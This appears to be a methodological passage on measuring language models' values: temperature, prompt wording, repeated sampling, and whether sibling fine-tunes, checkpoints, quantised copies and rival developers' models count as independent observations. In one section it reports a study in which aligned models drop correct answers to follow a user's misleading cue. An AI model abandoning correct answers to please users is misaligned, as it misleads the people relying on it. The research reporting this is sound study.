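When the model answers with a single token, the researcher can remove sampling noise by reading the probability of A directly. This is better than repeated sampling because it gives the same result as averaging infinitely many repeats. Miller recommends it wherever possible, but companies that offer models only through their own services rarely reveal the probabilities.

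Because of Miller's warning, Didenko and colleagues retested eleven of their models on the same items at the temperature each vendor recommends. No model's score changed significantly on either of their two value dimensions. The ranking of the models also barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the two settings. The distortion Miller describes seems to have been small for these models, perhaps because they strongly favor one answer on most of the items. A model whose answers split almost evenly on many items could behave quite differently.

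### One model at two temperatures

After that second run, Didenko and colleagues had English-language results for 31 combinations of model and temperature. They still had only twenty models.

For a one-token choice between A and B, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If the odds of A are 7 to 3 at temperature 1, they are 49 to 9 at temperature 0.5, so the probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.84. At temperature 2 it is 0.60. The probabilities at other temperatures can be calculated from the probability at one. Sampling the same model at a second temperature doesn't change the training data, the weights or the developer's decisions, so it can't serve as another draw from a population of models.

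Temperature is therefore a condition, like the dose of a drug given to the same patient on two occasions. The natural analysis compares each model with itself, as Didenko and colleagues did item by item. The item is the unit for a claim that a higher temperature moves one model's value score. A claim about language models in general starts from the eleven within-model differences, and fewer than eleven of these may be independent if some models are related.

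Messing uses the word "dose" too, and treats temperature as a fixed effect. Some studies average over several temperatures. Burnat and Davidson use seven answers per prompt, one at temperature 0, three at 0.4 and three at 0.8. This is a reasonable check that an effect doesn't depend on one temperature, but the average describes a mixture of temperatures that few users would encounter.

### Prompt wordings

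A value test usually wraps each item in standard instructions, such as "Choose option 1 or option 2 and reply with the number only." Another researcher might have written "Which option would you pick?" If the second wording makes a model more likely to choose option 1, it biases every answer collected with that wording, and repeating the question a thousand times won't average the bias out.

Messing gives a formula that makes this explicit. For a single model at a single temperature, with N items, V wordings and R repeats of each combination, the main parts of the variance of the average score are

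σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_item×wording/(NV) + σ²_repeat/(NVR)

The third term covers wordings that shift some items more than others. The number of repeats appears only in the last term, which is usually already tiny. The general effect of wording shrinks only if the researcher uses more wordings.

Suppose that different wordings shift the example model's value score with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that each wording shifts all items equally. With one wording and ten answers to each of 100 items, the standard error is 0.032 for a claim about that wording alone and 0.060 for a claim that covers other wordings. Collecting 1,000 answers per item lowers the 0.060 only to 0.058. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over five wordings, with two answers per item for each wording, lowers it to 0.039.

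Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from a model that Žatuchin fitted to real data, in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Their own test used a single prompt template, which they list as a limitation. Fifteen runs with the options in each order, instead of thirty in the fixed order, would have averaged out any general preference for the second option without adding runs.

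Ignoring prompt wording can make a large study less trustworthy than a small one. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, to simulate studies that used one language model as a judge with one prompt. With 100 matches, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value reasonably often. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a value that was slightly off. Both the choice of judge and the choice of wording contributed to this error.

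Some leaderboards publish intervals that reflect only repeated runs on the same tasks, and Messing advises readers to treat these as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 computer tasks, the published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated the intervals to include variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools), they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

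The effect of prompt wording varies widely between tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and that all wording effects together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the general effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%. But Didenko and colleagues cite work by Mizrahi and others in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had a pair of paraphrased prompts that produced negatively correlated rankings of the models. None of these results comes from a value test. Wording could matter more on value tests, because there is no correct answer to keep the model's choice stable, but researchers would need to measure this for their own items.

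The measured effect of wording also depends on what counts as a rewording. Messing tried a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because alternative wordings should keep the task and the answer format the same. Burnat and Davidson checked their paraphrases by having a language model rate how closely each pair matched, and all 20 pairs scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They plan to have three people rate the pairs as well, since the same model also judged the answers.

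### When repeated samples are worth paying for

Repeated samples are most useful when comparing two models at ordinary temperatures. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analysed more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on tests of ability, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question. In these differences, the noise from sampling answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the scores of a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 percentage points to be significantly different if each model answers each question once. If scores are averaged over many attempts at each question, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

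This happens because subtraction removes most of the differences between items but none of the sampling noise. In the earlier comparison of models X and Y, each model's probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.3 across 100 items, and the two sets correlated at 0.8. If the variance of each model's answers within an item averages 0.15, the standard error of the difference is 0.058 with one answer per item. It falls to 0.026 with ten answers and 0.020 with a hundred, close to the 0.019 it would reach with unlimited answers. Collecting ten answers per item is therefore well worth doing, but adding ninety more helps much less.

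Wang also points out that lowering the temperature changes the expected score, while averaging repeated samples does not. These results come from ability tests, and the balance may differ for value tests. A pilot with a few answers per item would show whether sampling noise is large enough to be worth reducing.

Repeated samples are essential for measuring how much a model's answers vary. With one answer per item, a value score of 0.5 could come from a model that splits evenly on each item or from one that always gives the same answer to each item, with those answers cancelling out across items. A second answer per item separates the two cases, because the two answers will match about half the time for the first model and always for the second. This works only if the temperature is above 0, because at 0 both models would appear to give the same answer every time.

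Detecting rare answers takes even more samples. If a model recommends something alarming in 1% of its answers to an item, ten samples have about a 10% chance of including such an answer, and 300 samples have a 95% chance.

Studies of variety in models' writing also depend on repeated samples. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the claim that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Part of it uses 50 responses from each of 43 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time." One response per model would be enough to measure how similar the models are to one another, but repeats are needed to test whether responses from different models are as similar as responses from the same model. Because all 2,150 responses are to a single prompt, they can't show whether the models would be as alike on other requests, such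 as for a joke or a bedtime story.

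## Are checkpoints, fine-tunes and models with a shared base separate observations?

For a claim about language models in general, adding models helps more than adding answers, but how much it helps depends on how closely the models are related. In the invented panel, each of the 12 base models has two fine-tunes. Let ρ now be the correlation between the value scores of two fine-tunes of the same base. The design effect is 1 + ρ, so the 24 models provide as much information as 24/(1 + ρ) independent ones. That is 24 if ρ is 0, 20 if it is 0.2, 16 if it is 0.5, and 12 if siblings always get identical scores. (This leaves aside anything that two bases from the same developer have in common.)

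ρ depends on how much siblings resemble each other compared with models in general. If every model on the market scored close to 0.6, two siblings would too, but one sibling's score wouldn't help predict how far the other is from the average.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Developers usually fine-tune their own base model on their own data, so it is hard to separate the effect of the base from the effect of fine-tuning in released models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two using OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two base models with public training recipes. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of multi-turn dialogues, while T5's had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base on both datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated each combination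 with three random seeds, which change things like the order of the training examples, producing 12 models.

They then scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model chooses how much of something to allocate. In one of the two versions of the prompt, it first says whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the model's average answers to the two versions, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

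Each model now had a list of 32 scores, and Itzhak and colleagues asked which models had similar lists. They used the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance from its own group (a) with its average distance from the other group (b). The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all the models. A score near 0 means the grouping is uninformative, and 1 is the maximum. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Only the grouping by base was statistically significant. When they compared the models on 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, the groupings by base and by instruction data were both significant, but base still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034).

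The effect is clearest in a test of whether prior beliefs sway a model's judgement of logical arguments. The developers' own fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 (OLMo) and 0.50 (T5). After the swap, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models still had positive scores.

Models also grouped by base more than by dataset in a second set, which other people had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another dialogue dataset.

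The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base (siblings) were 1.183 apart on average, only 11% closer than models with different bases, which were 1.327 apart. These distances give a rough estimate of the correlation, ρ. If each bias score is the sum of a base effect and an independent fine-tuning effect, the squared distance between siblings reflects only the fine-tuning variance, and that between non-siblings reflects both variances. The share of variance between bases is then about 1 − (1.183/1.327)², or 0.21. The same calculation for instruction data gives 0.07. With a ρ of 0.21, the invented panel's 24 models would count as about 20, much closer to 24 than to 12.

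Two bases are far too few to estimate this share well. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining data could come from those differences. Itzhak and colleagues also chose these two models partly because their fine-tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some biases.

They also used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it may preserve more of the base model than ordinary fine-tuning would. The Llama 2 and Mistral models partly answer this objection, because their makers fine-tuned all the weights.

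The biggest limitation of this evidence is that it covers cognitive biases rather than values. Few developers train a model specifically to resist a misleading number in a budgeting question, but many take care over how their models discuss religion or immigration. Fine-tuning could therefore affect values more than it affected cognitive biases.

### Luck in training

The three seeds show how much two models can differ even when they share a base and a dataset. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did. For some biases, one seed scored near zero and another scored much higher.

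Itzhak and colleagues also averaged the three seeds and compared the result with the developer's own fine-tuned model. Across the biases, the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They call these correlations strong, but the two sets of scores share only 24% and 35% of their variance. Part of the mismatch probably comes from low-rank training and from using only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Still, a researcher who reruns a published recipe cannot count on getting the same profile of biases.

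The seeds capture only random variation in fine-tuning, because pretraining a model several times would have cost too much. The experiment therefore can't show whether two bases made with the same recipe but different seeds would differ as much as OLMo and T5 do. If such bases come out nearly alike, each developer's two bases in the invented panel are hardly separate observations.

### What later training can change

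In studies that measured values directly, fine-tuning data had a large effect on them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, separately on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks. At regular intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They drew five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

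Two fine-tunes of the smallest Llama model ended up with clearly different stances on immigration. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. WildChat also made models from both families more neutral. The datasets lean the same way, with 72.3% of the sampled WildChat answers neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers supportive.

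The next stage of training, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually changed the models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as "minimal to no value drift", which slightly understates their results, since one method raised support for climate action by 0.27. They attribute the generally small changes to popular datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers rarely differ in stance. When they built pairs that did differ, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support for immigration by 0.53. Another method, PPO, had almost no effect with the same pairs because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

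Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from a commercial model. It traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning, but limits this claim to Gemini. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, examines three "hereditary traits" that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and other models lack, including confusion about dates and expressions of negative emotion. Removing the fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait, so the visible content of a dataset doesn't always predict what a model will inherit from it.

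The largest difference between a base model and its descendant comes from Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave multiple-choice questions to the base and aligned versions of five models, with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but followed the cue when it was present. The base version of Llama 3.1 flipped 11 times and the aligned version about 5,950 times. In four of the five families, the base's flip count was between 0.2% and 3.9% of its aligned version's. These are counts, not rates, so a base that knew fewer answers had fewer chances to flip, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

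This is compatible with the cross-tuning result because the two studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues show that alignment changes how a model behaves. It took four different bases from very few flips to between about 5,200 and 7,200 each. The correlation ρ measures whether two aligned models resemble each other more if they share a base. A shift that affects every family raises the average, but it doesn't make siblings any more or less alike relative to other models. Gupta and colleagues tested only one aligned model per base, so their data can't show whether siblings are more alike.

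Their result does matter for a panel that mixes base models with aligned ones, because the spread of scores could mostly reflect the difference between those two groups. A researcher might mistake this for variation among models in general.

### How much does a shared base fix?

Whether these models count as separate observations seems to depend on the trait. For cognitive biases, a shared base accounts for perhaps a fifth of the variance between fine-tunes, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only two bases. On political topics, fine-tuning data can give models with the same base very different stances and make unrelated models' stances similar. Alignment training creates most of the tendency to follow misleading cues, and nobody in these studies measured how similar this tendency is among models with the same base.

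None of these experiments estimates ρ for value scores. Bhatia and colleagues come closest, because they crossed four bases with two datasets, but they don't report how much the bases differed on the same data. A good estimate would need perhaps a dozen bases, each fine-tuned on the same few datasets. A researcher whose panel has several bases with at least two fine-tunes each can roughly estimate ρ from the panel and check whether the conclusion holds at both 12 and 24 models.

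Siblings in real panels also tend to share more than a base, because one developer's fine-tunes usually go through much of the same supervised fine-tuning before they separate. If that stage sets most of a model's stances, as it did in *Value Drifts*, two models that separate after it will probably have much more similar values than two that separate before it. A model made by training another for longer, as in Olmo 3, probably adds even less information than an ordinary sibling. If ρ were 0.9 for every pair in the invented panel, the 24 models would count as 12.6 independent ones.

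It helps to record both the base two models share and when they separated. A fine-tune that an outside group made with its own data is a better candidate for a separate observation than the developer's next release from the same pipeline.

### Checkpoints from one run

Successive checkpoints are a time series from a single training run. Each one starts from the weights of the one before, so neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar scores.

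Suppose a researcher tests 30 checkpoints from a run whose value score fluctuates around a steady level. Neighbouring scores correlate at 0.9, scores two steps apart at 0.81, and so on. The average of the 30 scores is then about as precise as the average of 2.3 independent ones. Even this overstates the precision, because scores often drift during training. The scores also all come from one run, so they provide no information about how a second run with a new seed would have turned out.

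Checkpoints can show when a model's values change. When the small Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. If the score then stayed roughly level, about 18 of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would give nearly the same result. Bhatia and colleagues find that most of the change happens early in several runs. The sample size for that claim is the eight runs, one for each combination of base model and dataset. Testing more checkpoints in each run would date the change more precisely but wouldn't increase the sample size.

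### Quantised copies

People often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. The result is a separate file, usually with its own name, but it comes from the same training as the original.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested how well models infer a hidden program from examples. Of their 105 runs, 81 provided usable output probabilities, but these came from only 46 distinct models because many runs used the same model at different levels of compression. In an analysis of whether models favour 1s over 0s, they described the compressed versions as "correlated replicas of one model", averaged each model's runs, and used a sample size of 46.

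Compression usually made little difference to the average scores. In a test of six models at several levels of compression, four kept roughly the same accuracy down to the lowest precision. The other two broke down at about 2 bits per weight, where one model's accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.07. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) found that compressed versions of larger models stay closer to the originals than those of smaller models.

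Copies with similar averages can still give different answers to individual questions. Ozelim and Zenil measured whether pairs of runs got the same questions right, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.17 across all pairs of runs and only 0.34 for copies of a single model, gpt-oss-20b.

Some of this disagreement comes from the software that runs the model. One Gemma model, run at temperature 0 both locally and through Google's service, gave identical answers only 18% of the time. It was right 47% of the time locally and 18% of the time through Google.

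A compressed copy of a model, or a copy run on different serving software, can look like a different model in the results. But compression and serving software are test conditions, like temperature. A researcher can average over them or study their effects within each model, but shouldn't count the copies as separate models.

### One model under two names

Two of the twenty models in GYROval, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, had identical shares of answers on all 214 items where they gave usable answers. The number of times each raw answer occurred also matched on every item. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the panel contains 19 models under 20 names.

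The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If two different models had a 90% chance of agreeing on each item, independently of the others, they would match on all 214 about once in six billion attempts. At 99%, they would match about 12% of the time. The match is therefore stronger evidence against two models that are merely related than against two slightly different versions of one network. This distinction hardly matters for counting models, because the second version would add almost no information to the first. Didenko and colleagues retested eleven models, including these two, in Russian and at a second temperature, so they already have the data for another check.

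Identical scores can also indicate a broken measurement. Ozelim and Zenil found two base models with different architectures but numerically identical scores. The software reported probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and the scores matched because the scoring procedure filled in the missing ones with a fixed small number. When they requested probabilities for more tokens, the scores differed. Looking at the raw answers before deleting an apparent duplicate can help catch such errors.

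### Testing for shared ancestry in the weights

Developers don't always disclose which base they used. GYROval's panel includes A-vibe and T-lite, models from two Russian companies. In a follow-up experiment on the internal workings of five models, Didenko and colleagues list versions of both with the same number of layers and the same layer width as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. All three may share a base, or the two companies may just have copied a published design. The weights of all three are public, so someone could compare them to find out.

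*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test whether two models were trained independently. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, which compute intermediate values. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them and rearranging the connections to match leaves the network's output unchanged. If two networks started from separate random weights, the 17th unit in one has no special relationship to the 17th unit in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but keeps their order.

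The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the pairs line up by position. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, which gives an exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible ones, including pairs with a model trained on an additional 750 billion tokens.

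This version requires the weights of both models and a shared architecture, and someone hiding a model's origin can defeat it by shuffling the units. A second version, which realigns the units first, works across different architectures and can identify which layers two models share. Its output behaves like a p-value in practice, but without a theoretical guarantee.

Using the second version, Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had supplied those of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Base models of different sizes can therefore be related. The four base models in *Value Drifts* include Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the four may not all have been trained independently.

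### Inferring ancestry from answers

Many models are available only through a company's service, which keeps the weights private. Two other methods need only the text the models produce.

PhyloLM borrows from population genetics. Yax and colleagues take 128 snippets of text about mathematics or code, cut each one off partway, and ask the model to continue it 32 times. They record the first four characters of each continuation. For two models with probabilities P₁ and P₂ of continuing a snippet in each possible way, the similarity is

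S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where the sums run over all the snippets and continuations. The distance is −log S. Suppose there is only one snippet with two possible continuations. If one model's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the other's are 0.6 and 0.4, S is 0.94 and the distance is 0.06. A standard algorithm then turns the distances into a family tree.

The method correctly reconstructed the known relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B. Across 111 open models and 45 closed ones, it mostly grouped models into their real families. Chat services add hidden text to the prompt, so two models may not be continuing the same snippet. Yax and colleagues could treat only 14 of the 45 closed models as free of this problem.

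In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the meaning of longer answers. They give each model 600 prompts from six public benchmarks and use a separate network to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then join each model's lists and compress the result into a short vector, the model's "DNA", which should be similar for related models.

They applied the method to 305 models from 153 organisations. They tested it on 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they assumed were unrelated. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a related pair above an unrelated one, was 0.992, compared with 0.788 for PhyloLM. But random pairs are easy to distinguish from related ones, because most of them probably come from different organisations and have little in common. The test gives little evidence about whether the method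 can do the harder task of telling whether two models from the same developer share a base.

Company names are not enough to identify related models. Wu and colleagues tested a baseline that treats models as related if and only if they come from the same organisation. It found only about a third of the related pairs, because many people fine-tune other organisations' models.

| Method | What it needs | What it compares | Main weakness |
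|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Both models' weights, same architecture | The order of hidden units | Shuffling the units defeats it |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Both models' weights | Hidden units after realignment | No exact p-value |
| PhyloLM | About 4,100 short continuations per model | The next four characters | Chat services add hidden text |
| LLM DNA | Answers to 600 prompts per model | The meaning of the answers | Tested mostly on easy comparisons |

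The methods also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Methods that compare outputs can detect similarity from any source. PhyloLM placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although different organisations had trained them from scratch. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, since all three learned from versions of the same web archive.

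### Why the family tree is really a network

A tree works well for tracing weights, because a fine-tune usually gets its weights from one parent. But models also learn from text that other models wrote. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. DeepSeek, for example, took several Qwen models and trained them on answers from its own model, so the resulting models have two parents. Wu and colleagues found that these models are close to the Qwen cluster, so on general questions the inherited weights seem to matter more than the teacher's answers. These studies have not shown that the same is true of values.

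WildChat is another link of this kind. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models trained on it become neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers, tended to respond neutrally or refuse. If so, a Llama model and a Qwen model trained on WildChat both get some of their neutrality from an OpenAI model that neither is derived from.

Even a base model may have acquired behaviour from aligned assistants before its own alignment began. Qwen2.5 was the exception in the study of misleading cues because its base version flipped more often than its aligned version, about 5,580 times compared with 3,680. Gupta and colleagues note that its developers had used earlier aligned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. They suggest that this may explain the result, but they couldn't test the idea.

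Because of these links, a model can belong to several overlapping groups, such as everything built on Qwen and everything trained on GPT-3.5's answers. Clustering by base model captures only the first kind of group. A mixed-effects model can represent both if someone specifies how strongly each pair of models correlates, but a test of ancestry doesn't provide those correlations. Such a test would almost certainly show that the two Llama models that *Value Drifts* trained on WildChat and Alpaca are related, yet they took different stances on immigration. It could also find no relation between a Llama 3 model and a Qwen 3 model that both learned from WildChat, and the two could still share a tendency towards neutrality.

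## Are models from different developers independent of one another?

Models from different developers may not be independent. Overlapping web data and training on other models' output could give them common tendencies even without shared weights. Researchers have mostly looked for these tendencies by checking whether models make the same mistakes on tests with right answers.

### Shared mistakes

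Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on a leaderboard from Stanford's Helm project. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among them at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

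Having the same developer or architecture explains only a small part of why models choose the same wrong answers. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, choose the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both miss. Having the same developer adds 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture adds 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer adds only 2.2 points, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often. Accurate models may agree partly because the questions they still miss tend to have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

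On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

Random picking gives too low a baseline, though, because models rarely choose each wrong option equally often. If the three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken models, two unrelated models will agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time when both are wrong.

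In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up or measure. Each model answered each question about 350 times, and the error was the number of powers of ten between the answer and the truth. The average errors of two models correlated at 0.83 across questions. The correlation fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 after Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of extreme questions and removed the tendency of all 15 models to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones.

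Models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than other models. This conflicts less with Kim and colleagues' result than it seems to, because their family effects were modest and they had about 60,000 pairs of models in which to detect them, while 15 models make only 105 pairs. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to judge product labels for online shops, the judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

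Models from different developers also made highly correlated forecasting errors in one study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

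That conclusion is too strong, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. For example, three models could have forecasts that average 0.65 on questions that turn out yes and 0.35 on questions that turn out no, and that otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the questions turn out yes, the models' errors would correlate at 0.75, and their mean squared error would be 0.16, close to the real models' 0.16 to 0.18. So a correlation near 0.77 could arise just because all three models are moderately unsure about the same events. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research rather than from these questions.

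### How many models is a panel worth?

The effective-sample-size formula for repeated answers also works for models, using the correlation between models' errors instead of the correlation between answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. People's errors on these items are also correlated, and Kohli estimates that human panels are worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

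In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five small models whether Linux software packages are relevant to cryptography. Across 63,529 packages, the number of yes votes per package varied 3.1 times as much as it would if the models voted independently and every package had the same chance of a yes. They conclude that the five models provide the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations. But this calculation uses votes rather than errors, so it counts real differences between packages as dependence. Five perfect models would count as one evaluation because they would always agree.

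| Study | Task | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Judging whether a sentence follows | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judging product labels | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Classifying software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Fermi estimates, one answer per model | 15 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Spiro | Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

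The last two effective numbers come from putting the published correlations into the same formula.

### Why these figures don't carry over to values

The figures in this table, such as 2.2, describe how well a panel of models can find a right answer, so they don't apply to a panel of value scores. A panel finds right answers badly if its members miss the same questions, because averaging can't remove an error that every member makes. A value item has no right answer, so a researcher can't tell which part of the models' agreement is error. Researchers who estimate an average value score also usually want to know about the models themselves, so an opinion that all the models share belongs in the estimate.

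Even when a task has a right answer, the effective size of a panel of models depends on what the panel is for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared a panel of 32 models with human annotators on three tasks, and measured the panel in three ways using the same model answers. The panel was equivalent to about 2 votes when judged by whether its members made the same errors, 2.3 to 3.8 people at reproducing the shares of annotators who chose each label, and 4.2 to 6.5 people in the variety of ways its members departed from those shares.

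Kohli's 0.39 measures whether two models tend to go wrong on the same items. The precision of an average over models depends instead on the ρ used earlier for sibling fine-tunes, which measures whether one model's overall score helps to predict another's. Two models' results can be correlated across items even when their overall scores are unrelated.

### Three kinds of agreement

Models can agree on a value test for three quite different reasons.

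An item push occurs when the question itself favors one answer. If the bakery item described the parents as cruel, nearly every model would advise the daughter to leave. Suppose two models each choose A on 70% of items. If each chose independently, with the same 70% chance of A on every item, they would agree 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. Now suppose that half of the items favor A so strongly that every model chooses it, and that on the rest each model independently chooses A 40% of the time. Both models still choose A on 70% of items, but they agree on 76%.

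A common lean is a tendency of all models across items, such as favouring individual choice over obedience.

Shared departures occur when some models differ from the common lean in the same direction, for example because one developer trained them all on the same dialogues.

This small panel has two models from each of three developers, P, Q and R. The models answer two items, and the goal is to estimate the average value score on these items over a population of developers. In the first row, each model has the same score on both items, and two models from one developer are no more alike than two from different developers. Each later row adds one kind of agreement.

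| Panel | P1 | P2 | Q1 | Q2 | R1 | R2 | Average | Standard error | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 6 |
| Item push (scores on each item) | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 6 |
| Common lean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.029 | 6 |
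| Shared departures | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 3.2 |

With an item push, every model scores 0.6 higher on one item than on the other. The models now look strikingly alike, but their value scores haven't changed, and neither has the precision of the average. (The push does add uncertainty to a claim about new items, and testing more models wouldn't reduce it.)

The common lean raises every score by 0.2. This changes the answer to the research question, but not its precision.

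The bottom row contains the same six scores as the top row, distributed differently among the developers. The average squared difference between models from the same developer is now 0.0017, compared with 0.0121 between developers, so ρ is 1 − 0.0017/0.0121, or 0.86. Dividing the six models by a design effect of 1.86 gives an effective sample size of 3.2. A researcher who ignored the developers would still calculate a standard error of 0.029, because that formula uses only the six scores.

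When different developers' models resemble one another, the average over developers becomes more precise. In the earlier example, the six developers' averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, and the 95% interval for the population was 0.52 to 0.64. If the averages had ranged only from 0.56 to 0.60, spaced in the same proportions, the interval would have been about 0.565 to 0.595.

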